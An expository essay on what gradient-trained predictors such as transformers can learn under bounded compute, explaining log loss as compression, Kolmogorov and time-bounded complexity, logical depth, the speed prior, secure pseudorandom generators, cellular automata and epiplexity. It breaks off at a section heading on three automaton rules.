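# What gradient-trained predictors can and cannot extract from data under bounded compute

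## The question and the concepts it needs

A next-token predictor is a program that reads a sequence and assigns a probability to each possible next symbol. Large language models are the best-known examples. Most are transformers, a neural network design introduced in 2017, and they get most of their abilities from training on next-token prediction. This training captures many regularities in the data but misses others, including some simple ones.

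Computers make "random" numbers by arithmetic, and programmers choose the arithmetic so that the output passes for chance. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, showed that a transformer can nonetheless learn to continue the output of small versions of one widely used family of generators, including generators whose constants it never met in training. The same kind of network fails on a rule that fits in about 33 bits. Pick ten positions in a string of fifty bits, keep the choice secret, and label each string by whether an odd number of ones falls on the chosen positions. There are about ten billion possible choices, and naming one of them takes log₂ of that number, a little over 33 bits. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, trained a transformer on a rule of nearly this size, eight positions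 out of sixty-four, with only the final answer as the target. It never improved on a guess. (Networks do learn such rules when the secret positions are few, as *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) documents.)

Both rules are short and a computer can apply either quickly, so neither the length of the rule nor the work of applying it explains the difference. Theorists have devised several measures of how simple, deep or unpredictable a string is. The question is whether any of them can be used to determine in advance which regularities a predictor with limited computing power will learn from its data.

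### How a next-token predictor learns

A token is the unit the model reads and predicts. In ordinary text it is a word or part of a word, and in the generator experiments it is a single number. The model's predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Next-token training adjusts the weights so that the model gives higher probability to each token that comes next in the data.

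The usual score is the log loss, which is log₂(1/p) bits when the model assigned probability p to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, one in a thousand gives about 10, and certainty gives 0. If a generator outputs integers from 0 to 255, a model with no information about the next one spreads its probability evenly and has a loss of 8 bits per number. A model that gives the right number a probability of 99 per cent has a loss of less than 0.02 bits.

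These bits are the same bits that measure file size. Arithmetic coding turns any next-token predictor into a compressor, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes. The encoder divides the interval from 0 to 1 among the possible first tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. It keeps the true token's piece, divides that piece in the same way for the second token, and so on. If the model gives the first token probability 1/2 and the second 1/4, the interval after these two tokens has width 1/8. A narrower interval takes more binary digits to locate. The number of digits is the sum of the log losses, here 1 + 2 = 3 bits, plus a small constant. The decoder runs the same model and makes the same divisions to recover the tokens. Lower loss therefore means a smaller file, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) concludes that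 the standard way of training language models is already a search for maximum compression.

The same accounting applies to the training run. If the model goes through its data once and the decoder repeats the training in step with the encoder, the compressed size of each batch is the model's loss on it just before training on it. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) shows that the compressed size of the whole dataset is therefore the sum of these losses. A model whose loss falls early compresses the data better than one that reaches the same final loss late.

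Some regularities barely affect the loss. Suppose a sequence consists of 64 random bits followed by the answer to the secret-positions rule. A model that has learned nothing has a total loss of 65 bits on this sequence. Learning the rule reduces the loss only to 64 bits, because no model can predict the random bits.

Training starts from random weights. The training program takes a batch of sequences, measures the loss, and uses calculus to find how the average loss on that batch would change if each weight increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats the process with another batch. This procedure is called gradient descent. Tao and Barkeshli used batches of 512 sequences and 50,000 to 100,000 such steps. Each step uses only the slopes at the current weights, averaged over a batch,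 and a different batch would have given a slightly different average. The procedure never checks a whole rule against the data. A regularity that barely shifts those averages therefore has almost no effect on how the weights change, even if a person could write it down briefly.

After training, each prediction takes one forward pass, in which the input goes through the network's layers in order and probabilities come out at the end. By a common estimate, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) also uses, a model with N weights performs about 2N arithmetic operations on each token. A model with 52 million weights, about the largest in the generator experiments, therefore performs about 100 million operations per token, however easy or hard the token is. Many of these operations run in parallel. Serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another,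 however many processors are available, and the number of layers limits the serial depth of a single pass. Most of Tao and Barkeshli's models had four layers. A model can get more depth through chain of thought, which means writing out intermediate steps as tokens before it answers. Each written token adds another forward pass that can build on the last.

### Short programs and hidden ones

In the theory of computation, a program is a finite string of bits that some fixed general-purpose computer can run. Changing the programming language changes the length of the shortest program for a given output by at most a constant, which is the same for every output, so theorists speak of "the" shortest program without naming the language. That constant could easily exceed the length of a 33-bit rule. Figures this small therefore count only the bits needed to pick one rule from an agreed family, such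 as all choices of ten positions from fifty.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny K, because "repeat 01 half a million times" is enough to produce it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a K of about a million, because there are too few short programs for most strings to have one. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by ten bits or more. No algorithm can compute K for every string. Because the definition ignores running time, a string can count as simple even if its shortest program would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

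An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. For a 100-bit input, n³ is a million steps, whereas trying every string of that length takes 2ⁿ steps, which is more than 10³⁰. Some polynomial-time algorithms are still too slow to use, such as one that takes n²⁰ steps, but in this literature "efficient" usually means computable in polynomial time and "infeasible" means not computable in polynomial time.

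A one-way function is quick to compute but infeasible to invert on typical outputs. The textbook candidate is multiplication of two large primes. Computing the product is quick, but no published method for a non-quantum computer efficiently recovers the primes when they are long enough. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, though modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do.

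A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. It is secure if no efficient test can tell its output from truly random bits. *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2020) lists secure generators among the many cryptographic tools that exist if and only if one-way functions do.

A generator is secure if its output passes every efficient test for randomness. As Finzi and colleagues recall, this holds exactly when no efficient predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin flip. If a secure generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the Kolmogorov complexity of the output is at most a few hundred bits plus the length of the generator's code, yet an efficient next-token predictor needs close to a million bits to encode it. The generators that Tao and Barkeshli's transformers learned to continue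 belong to a family that is not claimed to be secure in this sense, and their output only has to look random to ordinary statistical tests.

### Describing, running, finding

A combination lock with ten dials, each numbered 0 to 9, illustrates three quantities that are easy to confuse: the length of a solution's description, the time it takes to use the solution, and the time it takes to find it. The code is only ten digits long, or about 33 bits. Entering it takes a few seconds, but trying all ten billion combinations at one per second would take more than three hundred years.

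Now suppose that the lock is badly made, and each dial clicks faintly when it reaches the right digit. A thief can settle the dials one at a time and needs at most a hundred tries. The code is the same length and takes just as long to dial, so the only change is the information the thief gets from a wrong guess. The computation needed to find a rule therefore depends on the search method and on the feedback the data provide during the search, which is why it can differ so much between two rules of the same length. Gradient descent is one search method among many, and it depends heavily on feedback about partial progress, such as the clicks.

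A rule takes compute to run once it is known, and compute and data to find from examples. Neither amount follows from the length of the rule's description. A telephone directory is long, but anyone can use it at once and learn it by reading the entries. The equations of a weather simulation fit on a few pages, but computing a forecast from them can take a supercomputer hours. The seed and code of a secure generator are short and quick to run, but no efficient search can learn anything useful about the seed from the output. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the study of compression under time limits has made a similar shift, from whether a short description exists to whether anyone can find or even recognise it efficiently.

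### Three questions that are often merged

Arguments about what models learn tend to slide between claims about an ideal predictor, claims about an architecture and claims about training.

The ideal predictor is the one with the lowest possible loss, however much compute it takes to build or run. The process that generates the data, used as a model, achieves this loss, and no other model can do better on average. Given the code of a secure generator and somewhat more than 256 bits of its output, the ideal predictor would try every 256-bit seed, discard those that do not fit, and then predict the rest of the output without error. The search takes about 10⁷⁷ runs of the generator, which nobody will ever carry out, but the definition of the ideal predictor sets no limit on compute.

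Whether an architecture can represent a computation is a separate question. It can if some setting of the weights, however found, would make a network of a given size carry out the computation in a forward pass. Mathematicians answer the question by constructing such weights or by proving that none exist, and neither argument involves training data.

The function that training reaches also depends on the initial weights, the data and their order, the number of steps, and the target used in the loss. *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes the secret-positions rule as "easy to represent" for its transformer but "hard to learn" from answers alone.

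Perfect prediction of some data requires knowledge of the rule behind them, but this does not show that a model trained to predict the data will learn the rule. The requirement applies to an ideal predictor, and training may not produce one. It is just as common to make the opposite mistake and conclude from a failed training run that transformers cannot do the task. The failure shows only that one procedure did not succeed on one dataset within one budget.

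Proofs of failure need similar care. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that the standard lower bounds for gradient methods apply most cleanly to an idealised procedure that follows the average gradient over the entire data distribution, with some noise added. Applying such a bound to a particular training algorithm requires a further argument, which is not always available.

These distinctions matter in practice for regularities such as deep computations and cryptographic structure. Deep computations have short rules that take many steps in strict order, such as updating every cell in a row according to its neighbours, a thousand times over. These rules are often hard to run because a single forward pass has a limited number of layers. Cryptographic structure is found in ciphers, hash functions and secure generators, whose designers deliberately choose a rule that takes little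 compute to run but is as hard to find as they can make it.

Causal mechanisms are the processes that produce the data, such as gravity for a table of planetary positions, or the board and rules for a written list of game moves. A predictor may reach a low loss without learning them. For example, a model can forecast familiar orbits very well using a collection of shortcuts, and its loss on those orbits does not show whether it has learned gravity. The difference appears only when the task or the data change, such as when the model has to work out the force on a planet or predict an orbit unlike any in its training data.

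## Logical depth and time-bounded complexity

In the 1965 paper that introduced Kolmogorov complexity, Andrei Kolmogorov described its lack of a time limit as a deficiency. According to Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin (2023) in *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery*, he promised a further study but never published it, and other theorists later devised several measures that combine a program's length with its running time. These measures depend only on the string, so if one of them also tracked what a learner with limited compute picks up, we could use it to predict the result of training in advance.

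### Complexity with a time limit

The most direct repair is to limit the program's running time. The time-bounded complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. When t is small, that program usually contains x verbatim and prints it, so K^t(x) is slightly more than the length of x. As t grows, shorter but slower programs can finish in time, and K^t(x) falls until it reaches K(x).

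K^t can be far larger than K. For any computable time limit t, such as 2ⁿ steps for strings of n bits, some n-bit string cannot be output within the limit by any program shorter than n bits, because there are fewer such programs than n-bit strings. The alphabetically first such string therefore has a K^t of at least n. But a program with no time limit can compute that string from its definition, using only the number n and a fixed amount of code. For n equal to a million, K^t is at least a million bits, while K is about 20 bits plus a constant.

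Semenov and colleagues also recall Leonard Adleman's more natural example from 1979. The number 2¹³⁶ + 1 has a short description and is easy to compute from it. Its largest prime factor can be described just as briefly, as "the largest prime factor of 2¹³⁶ + 1", but computing it from that description requires factoring. A laptop can now factor 2¹³⁶ + 1, which has 41 digits, in seconds, but larger numbers can still be hard to factor.

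An algorithm can compute K^t if the deadline t is computable. It runs every program up to slightly longer than x for t steps and returns the length of the shortest one that outputs x. This method fails for K, which has no deadline, because a program that is still running might yet output x. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016) shows conversely that for any computable upper bound on K, some computable deadline makes K^t no larger than that bound on every string. A trained language model used as a compressor provides such a bound, once the size of the decoder is added to that of the compressed file.

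K^t is computable, but trying all programs takes exponential time. Liu and Pass proved that one-way functions exist if and only if, for polynomial time bounds t, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on a noticeable fraction of strings. One half of the connection is easy to see. The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has a small K^t and a random string almost always has a large one, so an algorithm that computed K^t quickly and reliably could tell them apart.

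The choice of machine matters more for K^t than for K. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits, but for K^t it can also change the running time, in general by a polynomial in t, according to *Algorithmic statistics*. For example, a machine with a single tape may need t² steps to do what a machine with several tapes does in t. Statements about K^t are therefore reliable only if they still hold when t is replaced by roughly t².

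### Logical depth

Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, studied the same trade-off by holding the program's length near its minimum and measuring how long it runs. He had the idea in the 1970s, published a full account in 1988 and summarised it in a later lecture. He wanted to distinguish organised objects from random ones. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he contrasts a fossil, which is plausible only as the product of a long evolution, with the matching surfaces of broken glass, which a hammer can produce in an instant.

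Bennett rejected the obvious definition of depth, the running time of the shortest program, because it is unstable. Suppose that the shortest program for a 1,000-bit string has 990 bits and runs for a trillion steps, while a program that simply prints the string has 1,010 bits and runs for about a thousand steps. The obvious definition gives a depth of a trillion steps only because the slower program is 20 bits shorter. A slight change to the string, or a different machine, could make the printing program the shorter one, and the depth would drop by a factor of a billion.

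Bennett therefore added a significance parameter, s, and allowed every program within s bits of the shortest:

depth_s(x) = the smallest t such that some program shorter than K(x) + s bits outputs x within t steps.

In the example, depth is a trillion steps at s = 10 and about a thousand steps at s = 30. The parameter s works like a significance level in statistics. If coin flips supply the bits of a program, a given program is 2ˢ times less likely to come up than one that is s bits shorter, so a saving of s bits is evidence against coincidence at odds of 2ˢ to 1. A later essay, *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012), calls the running time the "quantifier" of an object's nontriviality and s its "certifier".

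The final definition, from 1988, adds a refinement by defining depth as the time needed to generate x from an input that is itself random, meaning a program that cannot be shortened by s bits or more. Bennett's lecture expresses nearly the same idea in probabilities. Among randomly typed programs that output x, if those that finish within t steps make up less than a fraction 2⁻ᵇ of the total probability, then x is t-deep with b bits of confidence. The refinement covers strings that have no single short, fast program but have a vast number of slightly longer fast ones, which together could make a quick origin likely. Bennett thought such strings were possible, but there is no proof that they exist.

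No algorithm can compute depth, because the definition contains K. Upper bounds can often be found by simulation. If a computer can start from a simple input and simulate in t steps the process that made an object, the object is unlikely to be much deeper than t. Lower bounds require a proof that no equally simple cause could have produced the object faster. Bennett used the same kind of construction that separates K^t from K to prove that deep strings exist, but carrying it out takes double-exponential time. Claims that naturally occurring data are deep are nearly always conjectures.

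Depth also has the polynomial uncertainty of K^t. Bennett said the definition is meaningful only for messages longer than the code needed for one simple machine to simulate another, typically a few thousand bits. The ten secret positions amount to only 33 bits, so depth is not meaningful for them alone, but it is for a long string that the rule helps to produce.

*Computational Depth* (Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues, 2001) proposed a version of logical depth that is easier to work with, and a fuller account followed in 2006. It defines the computational depth of x at time t as K^t(x) − K(x), the number of extra bits a program needs to produce x within time t. Logical depth, depth_s(x), is at most t exactly when this difference is less than s. *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (Antunes, Matos and colleagues, 2008) accordingly treats depth as a trade-off between computation time and excess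 program length. Measuring depth in bits rather than steps puts it on the same scale as a predictor's loss, but it remains uncomputable because the definition still contains K.

Antunes and colleagues showed that at least 2^(n/2) strings of n bits have a computational depth of roughly n/2, even with a deadline of 2ⁿ steps. This is a tiny share of all n-bit strings, about one in 10¹⁵ when n is 100. They also connected depth to the average running time of algorithms. Suppose each input x arrives with probability 2^(−K^t(x)), so that strings with short, fast programs are common. An algorithm then runs in polynomial time on average exactly when its running time is at most exponential in the input's computational depth, apart from polynomial factors. It can be slow on deep inputs because they are rare. This result links depth to the difficulty of processing a given string with a known algorithm,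 but it does not address learning.

Depth is also closely related to sophistication, the length of the part of a string's best description that captures the string's structure. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) describes an earlier proof that the two coincide once an extremely fast-growing function rescales the running times.

### Adding time to length

Leonid Levin proposed in 1973 to put length and time into a single number. Levin's complexity, written Kt(x) without a superscript, is the smallest value of

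program length + log₂(running time)

over all programs that output x. Doubling the running time costs one bit, and a program that runs for a trillion steps pays about 40 bits for its slowness. The logarithm has a technical justification, which *Algorithmic statistics* mentions: on suitable machines a change of machine multiplies the time by a constant, so its logarithm grows by a constant, just as the program length does.

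Kt(x) is roughly the logarithm of the number of steps a search through programs takes to find x. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes this search, which runs in phases. In phase i, every program of length ℓ up to i runs for 2^(i−ℓ) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A program that outputs x does so in phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i. Phase i takes at most about 2^i steps, so the search reaches x after roughly 2^Kt(x) steps. The search also shows that Kt is computable, although computing it may take exponential time.

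Kt therefore seems to include the time needed to find a program, but only by a blind search, which tries programs in order of length and time and doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones. For the combination lock with ten dials, this search takes equally long whether or not the dials click. Two rules of the same length and running time have nearly the same Kt even if gradient descent finds one within an hour and never finds the other.

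The speed prior applies the same idea to prediction. A prior assigns probabilities before any data arrive. Ray Solomonoff's prior, from the 1960s, gives each program of length ℓ a weight of 2^(−ℓ) and predicts by adding up the weights of all programs consistent with the data so far. It predicts extremely well, but no algorithm can compute it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior of 2002 also penalizes a program's running time t, giving it a weight of 2^(−2ℓ)/t up to a constant factor. Filan and colleagues analyse a variant with weight 2^(−ℓ)/t. The guiding postulate, as *The New AI* states it, is that the total probability of all objects that no method can compute within time t should be at most inversely proportional to t.

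Both versions of the prior are computable. Filan and colleagues proved that when either one predicts a sequence that some program generates in polynomial time, the number of wrong guesses grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. They also proved that no algorithm computes either prior in polynomial time on all strings, but that Schmidhuber's original can be computed in polynomial time along a sequence that is itself generated in polynomial time.

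These results are compatible with the existence of secure generators, which are fast programs whose output no efficient predictor can guess. The theorems give an efficient predictor for every fast program, but they concern one fixed program and a sequence that keeps growing, and they treat anything that depends only on the program as a constant. For a generator with a 128-bit seed, that constant is at least 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, because the search has to give time to the programs for all the other seeds before it can single out the right one.

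### Four strings compared

The table compares the measures on four long strings. A step is one basic operation of an ordinary computer, and the deadline t is 10¹² steps. The significance parameter is a few thousand bits, large enough that small differences in code length don't matter. The figures are rough, and those for the generator assume that secure generators exist.

| String | K | K^t | Logical depth | What an efficient predictor could achieve |
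|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million zeros | Tens of bits | Tens of bits | About 10⁶ steps, the time to write the output | About 20 bits of loss in total |
| A million coin flips | About a million bits | About a million bits | About 10⁶ steps | A million bits of loss |
| The first million decimal digits of π | At most a few thousand bits | At most a few thousand bits | At most about 10¹⁰ steps | Almost no loss with a formula for π built in; 3.3 million bits from digit statistics |
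| A million bits from a secure generator with a 128-bit seed | At most a few thousand bits | At most a few thousand bits | At most about 10⁸ steps | Close to a million bits of loss without the seed |

The million zeros are simple by every measure. A predictor with no prior information can use a counting rule that assigns probability (k + 1)/(k + 2) to another zero after k zeros in a row. Over the whole string, these probabilities multiply to 1/1,000,001, so the total loss is about 20 bits.

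The coin flips have the largest K and K^t in the table, but they are as shallow as the zeros because their shortest program is essentially a copy of the string, and copying is fast. Bennett intended depth to work this way, since a random string shows no sign of a long history.

The digits of π look random too. Grassberger (2012) points out in *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* that all digits, pairs and triples appear equally often, although a very short program prints the whole sequence. A simple program based on a series needs about 10¹¹ steps for a million digits. Programs that use faster multiplication need perhaps a hundredth of that but are longer, so the depth depends on whether s is large enough to allow the extra length. Bennett gave the second million digits as an example of a string that might be deep, and added that nobody had proved it.

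Grassberger also distinguishes the first N digits from N consecutive digits starting anywhere. The second case is closer to training a model on excerpts of text. Specifying one of a million starting positions takes about 20 bits. Each digit provides 3.32 bits, so a predictor that already had the digits stored would need to read six or seven of them to locate its position.

The generator's output has a short description and is quick to produce, so K^t is as small as K and the string is shallow. Its values in these three columns are nearly the same as those for the digits of π, and not far from those for the zeros. It resembles the coin flips only in the last column.

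The last column is meaningful only for a predictor that existed before the seed was drawn at random, because for any single string there is a program that has the string built in and predicts it perfectly. Neither K^t nor depth includes the computation needed to find the seed, since both take a minimum over all programs and the program that attains it already contains the correct seed. The seed adds 128 bits to that program's length and almost nothing to its running time, whereas finding the seed by trial could take 2¹²⁸ runs of the generator.

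Replacing the secure generator with a badly designed one of the same size would leave K, K^t and depth roughly unchanged, but the achievable loss could fall from a million bits to a few hundred. The output would reveal more about the seed, and none of the three measures depends on how much it reveals.

### The slow growth law and the depth of trained weights

Bennett's main theorem about depth is the slow growth law. A fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. The proof uses his final definition of depth, the time needed to generate x from a program that is itself random. Suppose a fast program P turns a shallow string y into x. Because y is shallow, it has a fast program q that can be compressed by at most s bits. Joining q and P gives a fast program for x. Compressing the joined program by much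 more than s bits plus the length of P would give a description of q more than s bits shorter than q, which is impossible. So x is shallow too, at a significance level raised by about the length of P.

The law holds in several settings. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) gives a more direct proof for infinite sequences, and Doty and Moser (2007), in *Feasible Depth*, proved versions in which all the machines involved have finite memory or run in polynomial time. Computational depth is a partial exception. Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues (2006), in *Low-Depth Witnesses are Easy to Find*, showed that efficient processes cannot increase it if standard hardness assumptions hold, and that some such assumption is necessary.

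Training turns data, code and random numbers into weights. We can infer from Bennett's law that the compute spent on training limits the logical depth of the weights, but this is not a theorem about neural networks. The inference holds only if the training program is short compared with the significance level, the data is shallow to begin with, and the compute includes everything that went into the result, such as simulators that the model consulted or other models that wrote its data.

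That last premise fails for most language models, because their training data contain deep objects. Bennett's example of such an object is the pull-tab of a beer can, which is worthless but so implausible without a civilisation behind it that it makes the ground it lies on nearly as deep as the civilisation. Text from the internet is full of deep objects, such as mathematical tables, records of chess games, genome sequences and the results of long simulations. A model can copy a deep string from its data with only the computation needed to read it. The correct bound is therefore that the weights are unlikely to be much deeper than the data and the training time together allow, and nobody knows how deep a corpus of human text is.

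A corpus of shallow documents could in principle be deep, so checking the documents one at a time is not enough. Bennett gives a construction that takes the bitwise XOR of a deep string x and a random string r of the same length to produce a third string y. Individually, r and y are both random and therefore shallow, but the pair is deep because XORing them quickly recovers x.

The premises do hold in some laboratory settings. For example, Tao and Barkeshli trained their transformers on sequences that a few lines of code generated quickly. In such cases the law sets a meaningful limit. Suppose a run uses 10²⁴ operations on shallow data. Even if a change of machine squares the running time to 10⁴⁸, the weights are very unlikely to contain the result of a computation that has no shortcut and takes 10⁶⁰ steps.

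Even then, the bound applies only to the weights as a stored string, not to what the model can produce when it runs. A short program for π is shallow, however deep the digits it prints are. Similarly, a model that writes out a long chain of thought adds computing steps that were not part of its training, so its outputs may be deeper than its weights.

The slow growth law also doesn't help predict which secrets a model can discover. A 128-bit seed is a random string, so it is shallow. The pair formed by the seed and the generator's output is also shallow, because anyone can flip 128 coins and run the generator quickly. The law therefore doesn't rule out a short training run that ends with the seed in the weights. The obstacle is that no efficient procedure can recover the seed from the output.

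### A 2018 conjecture about deep networks

Hoang and Guerraoui (2018) used logical depth to explain why networks with many layers outperformed networks with few in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?* They proposed three conjectures. The first is that most real-world data and problems have a Kolmogorov complexity above a billion bits, which would explain why machine learning beats programs written by hand. The second is that most of them also have a large "non-parallelizable logical depth", meaning that their shortest descriptions take a long time to run even on many processors. The third is that, among networks of equal Kolmogorov complexity, those with more layers compute functions with more of this depth.

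The argument depends on the number of serial steps, not the total number of steps. A wide network with few layers can perform as many operations as a narrow one with many, but extra layers let a network perform more steps in sequence. Hoang and Guerraoui connected this to the open question in complexity theory of whether P equals NC. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NC is the class that a polynomial number of processors can solve together in a time bounded by some fixed power of log n, where n is the input size. Most theorists believe that some problems in P are not in NC, because their steps have to follow one another.

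Hoang and Guerraoui then cited the depth of practical networks as strong evidence that P and NC differ. The input to a network is usually less than a billion bits, and log₂ of a billion is about 30. They reasoned that if every problem in P were in NC, about 30 layers should be enough. But researchers had reported improvements from networks with more than 1,200 layers.

The success of a 1,200-layer network is weak evidence about whether its task lies in NC. NC allows parallel running time to grow as any fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. If that logarithm is 30, its square is 900 and its cube is 27,000, so 1,200 layers are compatible with either answer. Membership in NC depends on how running time grows as inputs become arbitrarily large, so no experiment at one input size can settle it. Adding layers also adds weights and can change how training proceeds, so an improvement does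 not show that the task needed more sequential steps. The conjecture about real-world data is hard to prove, as claims about logical depth generally are, because a proof would have to show that no equally short description runs faster. Hoang and Guerraoui supported it with examples, including images, music and the growth of an embryo from its DNA.

They concluded that machine learning was unlikely to replace predictive models that need a huge amount of unavoidable computing time, because even the deepest networks of the day performed only a few hundred steps in sequence. Chain of thought has since removed that limit. They also expected that models which compute for longer would take longer to train, and suggested dividing the learning into stages, as chess players do when they study endgames separately from whole games. This suggestion concerns how hard it is to find a model, and it does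 not follow from logical depth.

In one example, they attributed the unpredictability of certain cellular automata, such as rule 30, to a logical depth far beyond that of human brains and existing networks. Experimenters can test whether networks fail as the number of steps grows, because a cellular automaton's rule is known and tiny, and the number of steps can be set exactly.

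## Cellular automata, and a measure of what a bounded learner can extract

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, that changes step by step. The next value of a cell depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives a new value for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram, who began studying these systems in the early 1980s, numbered each rule by reading its eight new values as a binary number. Since 30 is 00011110 in binary, rule 30 has this table:

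| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the centre cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

We can compute one step of rule 30 on the row 01100100 by treating the row as a ring, so that the last cell is the left neighbour of the first. The first cell and its neighbours form the pattern 001, so its new value is 1. The second cell's pattern is 011, which also gives 1, and the third cell's is 110, which gives 0. The other cells follow in the same way, and the new row is 11011110. The formula left XOR (centre OR right) gives the same values as the table, where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

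Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so each step moves the whole row one place to the right and flips every bit. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, and the result is the starting row moved 48 places, so there is no need to compute the steps in between. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30, whose rows look like noise. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can obtain its result with much less work than running every step. Rule 30 is a standard candidate, but nobody has proved that it is irreducible. In rule 54, small patterns called gliders travel across a regular background and collide, so an observer who knows the gliders can predict part of the result.

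Kolmogorov complexity, K^t and logical depth hardly distinguish these three rules, because one short program can compute the result of each from the starting row. Only the 8-bit rule number changes, and 48 steps on 64 cells take 3,072 cell updates. Yet networks trained on the three rules perform very differently. Finzi and colleagues introduced epiplexity in January 2026 to measure such differences.

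### Separating structure from noise

Earlier theorists had tried to separate the structure in a string from its noise. Moshe Koppel introduced one measure of that structure, called sophistication, in 1988. In one common version, the sophistication of a string x is the length of the shortest program that describes a set of strings in which x is a typical member. A million coin flips are a typical member of the set of all million-bit strings, which has a very short description, so their sophistication is close to zero. A million zeros also have low sophistication, because the set containing only that string has a very short description too.

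Sophistication allows unlimited computing time, so it classifies the output of a secure pseudorandom generator as simple. Adding a time limit does not fix the definition. Finzi and colleagues show that a single short program can then serve as the structure of every string, so all strings have the same small amount of structure. This program takes another program as its data, runs it, and stops when the time is up.

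V-information, which Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed in 2020, starts from a chosen family of predictors. The V-entropy of the data is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family achieves, and the V-information in a clue is the amount by which the clue lowers that loss. For a family of fast predictors, an encrypted message may contain no V-information about the original text, even if unlimited computation could recover it. V-entropy measures how unpredictable the data are to the family, but not how much information a good predictor must contain. The definition also limits only the computation used to make predictions, not the computation used to find the predictor.

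Epiplexity is based on a two-part code, which first describes a model and then encodes the data with that model's predictions. A model here is a program that can do two things within T steps: compute the probability of any given dataset and draw a random dataset from its own distribution. For data X from some random source, let P* be the program of this kind with the smallest value of

length of the program + its expected log loss on X.

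The epiplexity of X, written S_T(X), is the length of P*, and the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), is the expected loss of P*. If several programs tie, P* is the shortest of them.

Suppose a source produces a million bits in which every second bit repeats the bit before it. A program that treats all bits as coin flips might be 100 bits long, and its loss would be a million bits. A program that exploits the repetition might be 300 bits long, with a loss of 500,000 bits. The sum of length and loss is much smaller for the second program, so the data have an epiplexity of about 300 bits and a time-bounded entropy of about 500,000 bits. Pure coin flips and plain repetition both have very low epiplexity, because in each case the best program is very short.

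For secure generators, Finzi and colleagues prove what K^t could not express. Let a generator stretch k random bits into n, and let ε be the largest margin by which an efficient test can tell its output from coin flips. With a polynomial time limit,

H_T > n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε,

where c is a constant. For a secure generator ε is so small that nε hardly matters, so an efficient observer finds almost n bits of noise and almost no structure.

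The proof turns a good predictor into a test for randomness. Suppose an efficient program encodes some strings in t bits fewer than their length n. Probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so at most 2^(n−t) strings can have such a short code, and a random string is one of them with probability at most 2⁻ᵗ. Checking the code length is an efficient test, so the generator's output must pass it. Its strings can therefore have short codes only slightly more often than random strings do. Summing over all values of t shows that the average saving is at most about one bit. A program that models the output as coin flips needs n bits plus a constant in total, so the epiplexity can be at most about that constant plus one bit.

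### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate how much information each one has learned. Their simpler method first measures the compressed size of the training data by summing the losses over a single training pass. The compressed data also determines the final weights, because the decoder repeats the training. Subtracting the code length of the data under the final model therefore leaves an estimate of the information in the model alone. This estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level.

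If the loss falls linearly from 8 bits per token to 2 over the first million tokens and then stays there, the area between the loss curve and its final value is ½ × 6 × 1,000,000, or 3 million bits. The area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for a repeating string, because the loss falls almost at once.

Finzi and colleagues say that this estimate is not rigorous, for two reasons. Both code lengths are only upper bounds on the corresponding Kolmogorov complexities, and the difference between two upper bounds need not be an upper bound on the difference between the complexities. The subtraction also relies on the symmetry of information, a theorem which guarantees that a program of about the right length exists, but not that it runs in the time allowed.

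Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe a stricter method that produces an explicit code. A teacher network trains on the real data. A student network generates candidate batches from its own predictions, using random numbers that the encoder and decoder share. The encoder accepts one candidate, chosen so that accepted batches follow the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. The code records only which candidate the encoder accepted. This takes roughly as many bits as the student's loss on the teacher's samples minus the teacher's loss on them. When student and teacher agree, the code needs almost no bits, however noisy the data are.

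The decoder can rebuild the student from this record without the teacher. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that the code length includes anything the student learned early and later forgot. They also found that larger networks reached the same loss with shorter codes, even as the number of weights grew a hundredfold, so the size of a network is a poor measure of how much it has learned.

Finzi and colleagues found that the area under the loss curve was typically several times larger than the stricter estimate, but that datasets ranked similarly under both. With either method, they train networks of many sizes and keep the one with the shortest total code within a compute budget. The budget includes the training run, because the decoder has to repeat it.

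### Forty-eight steps of three rules

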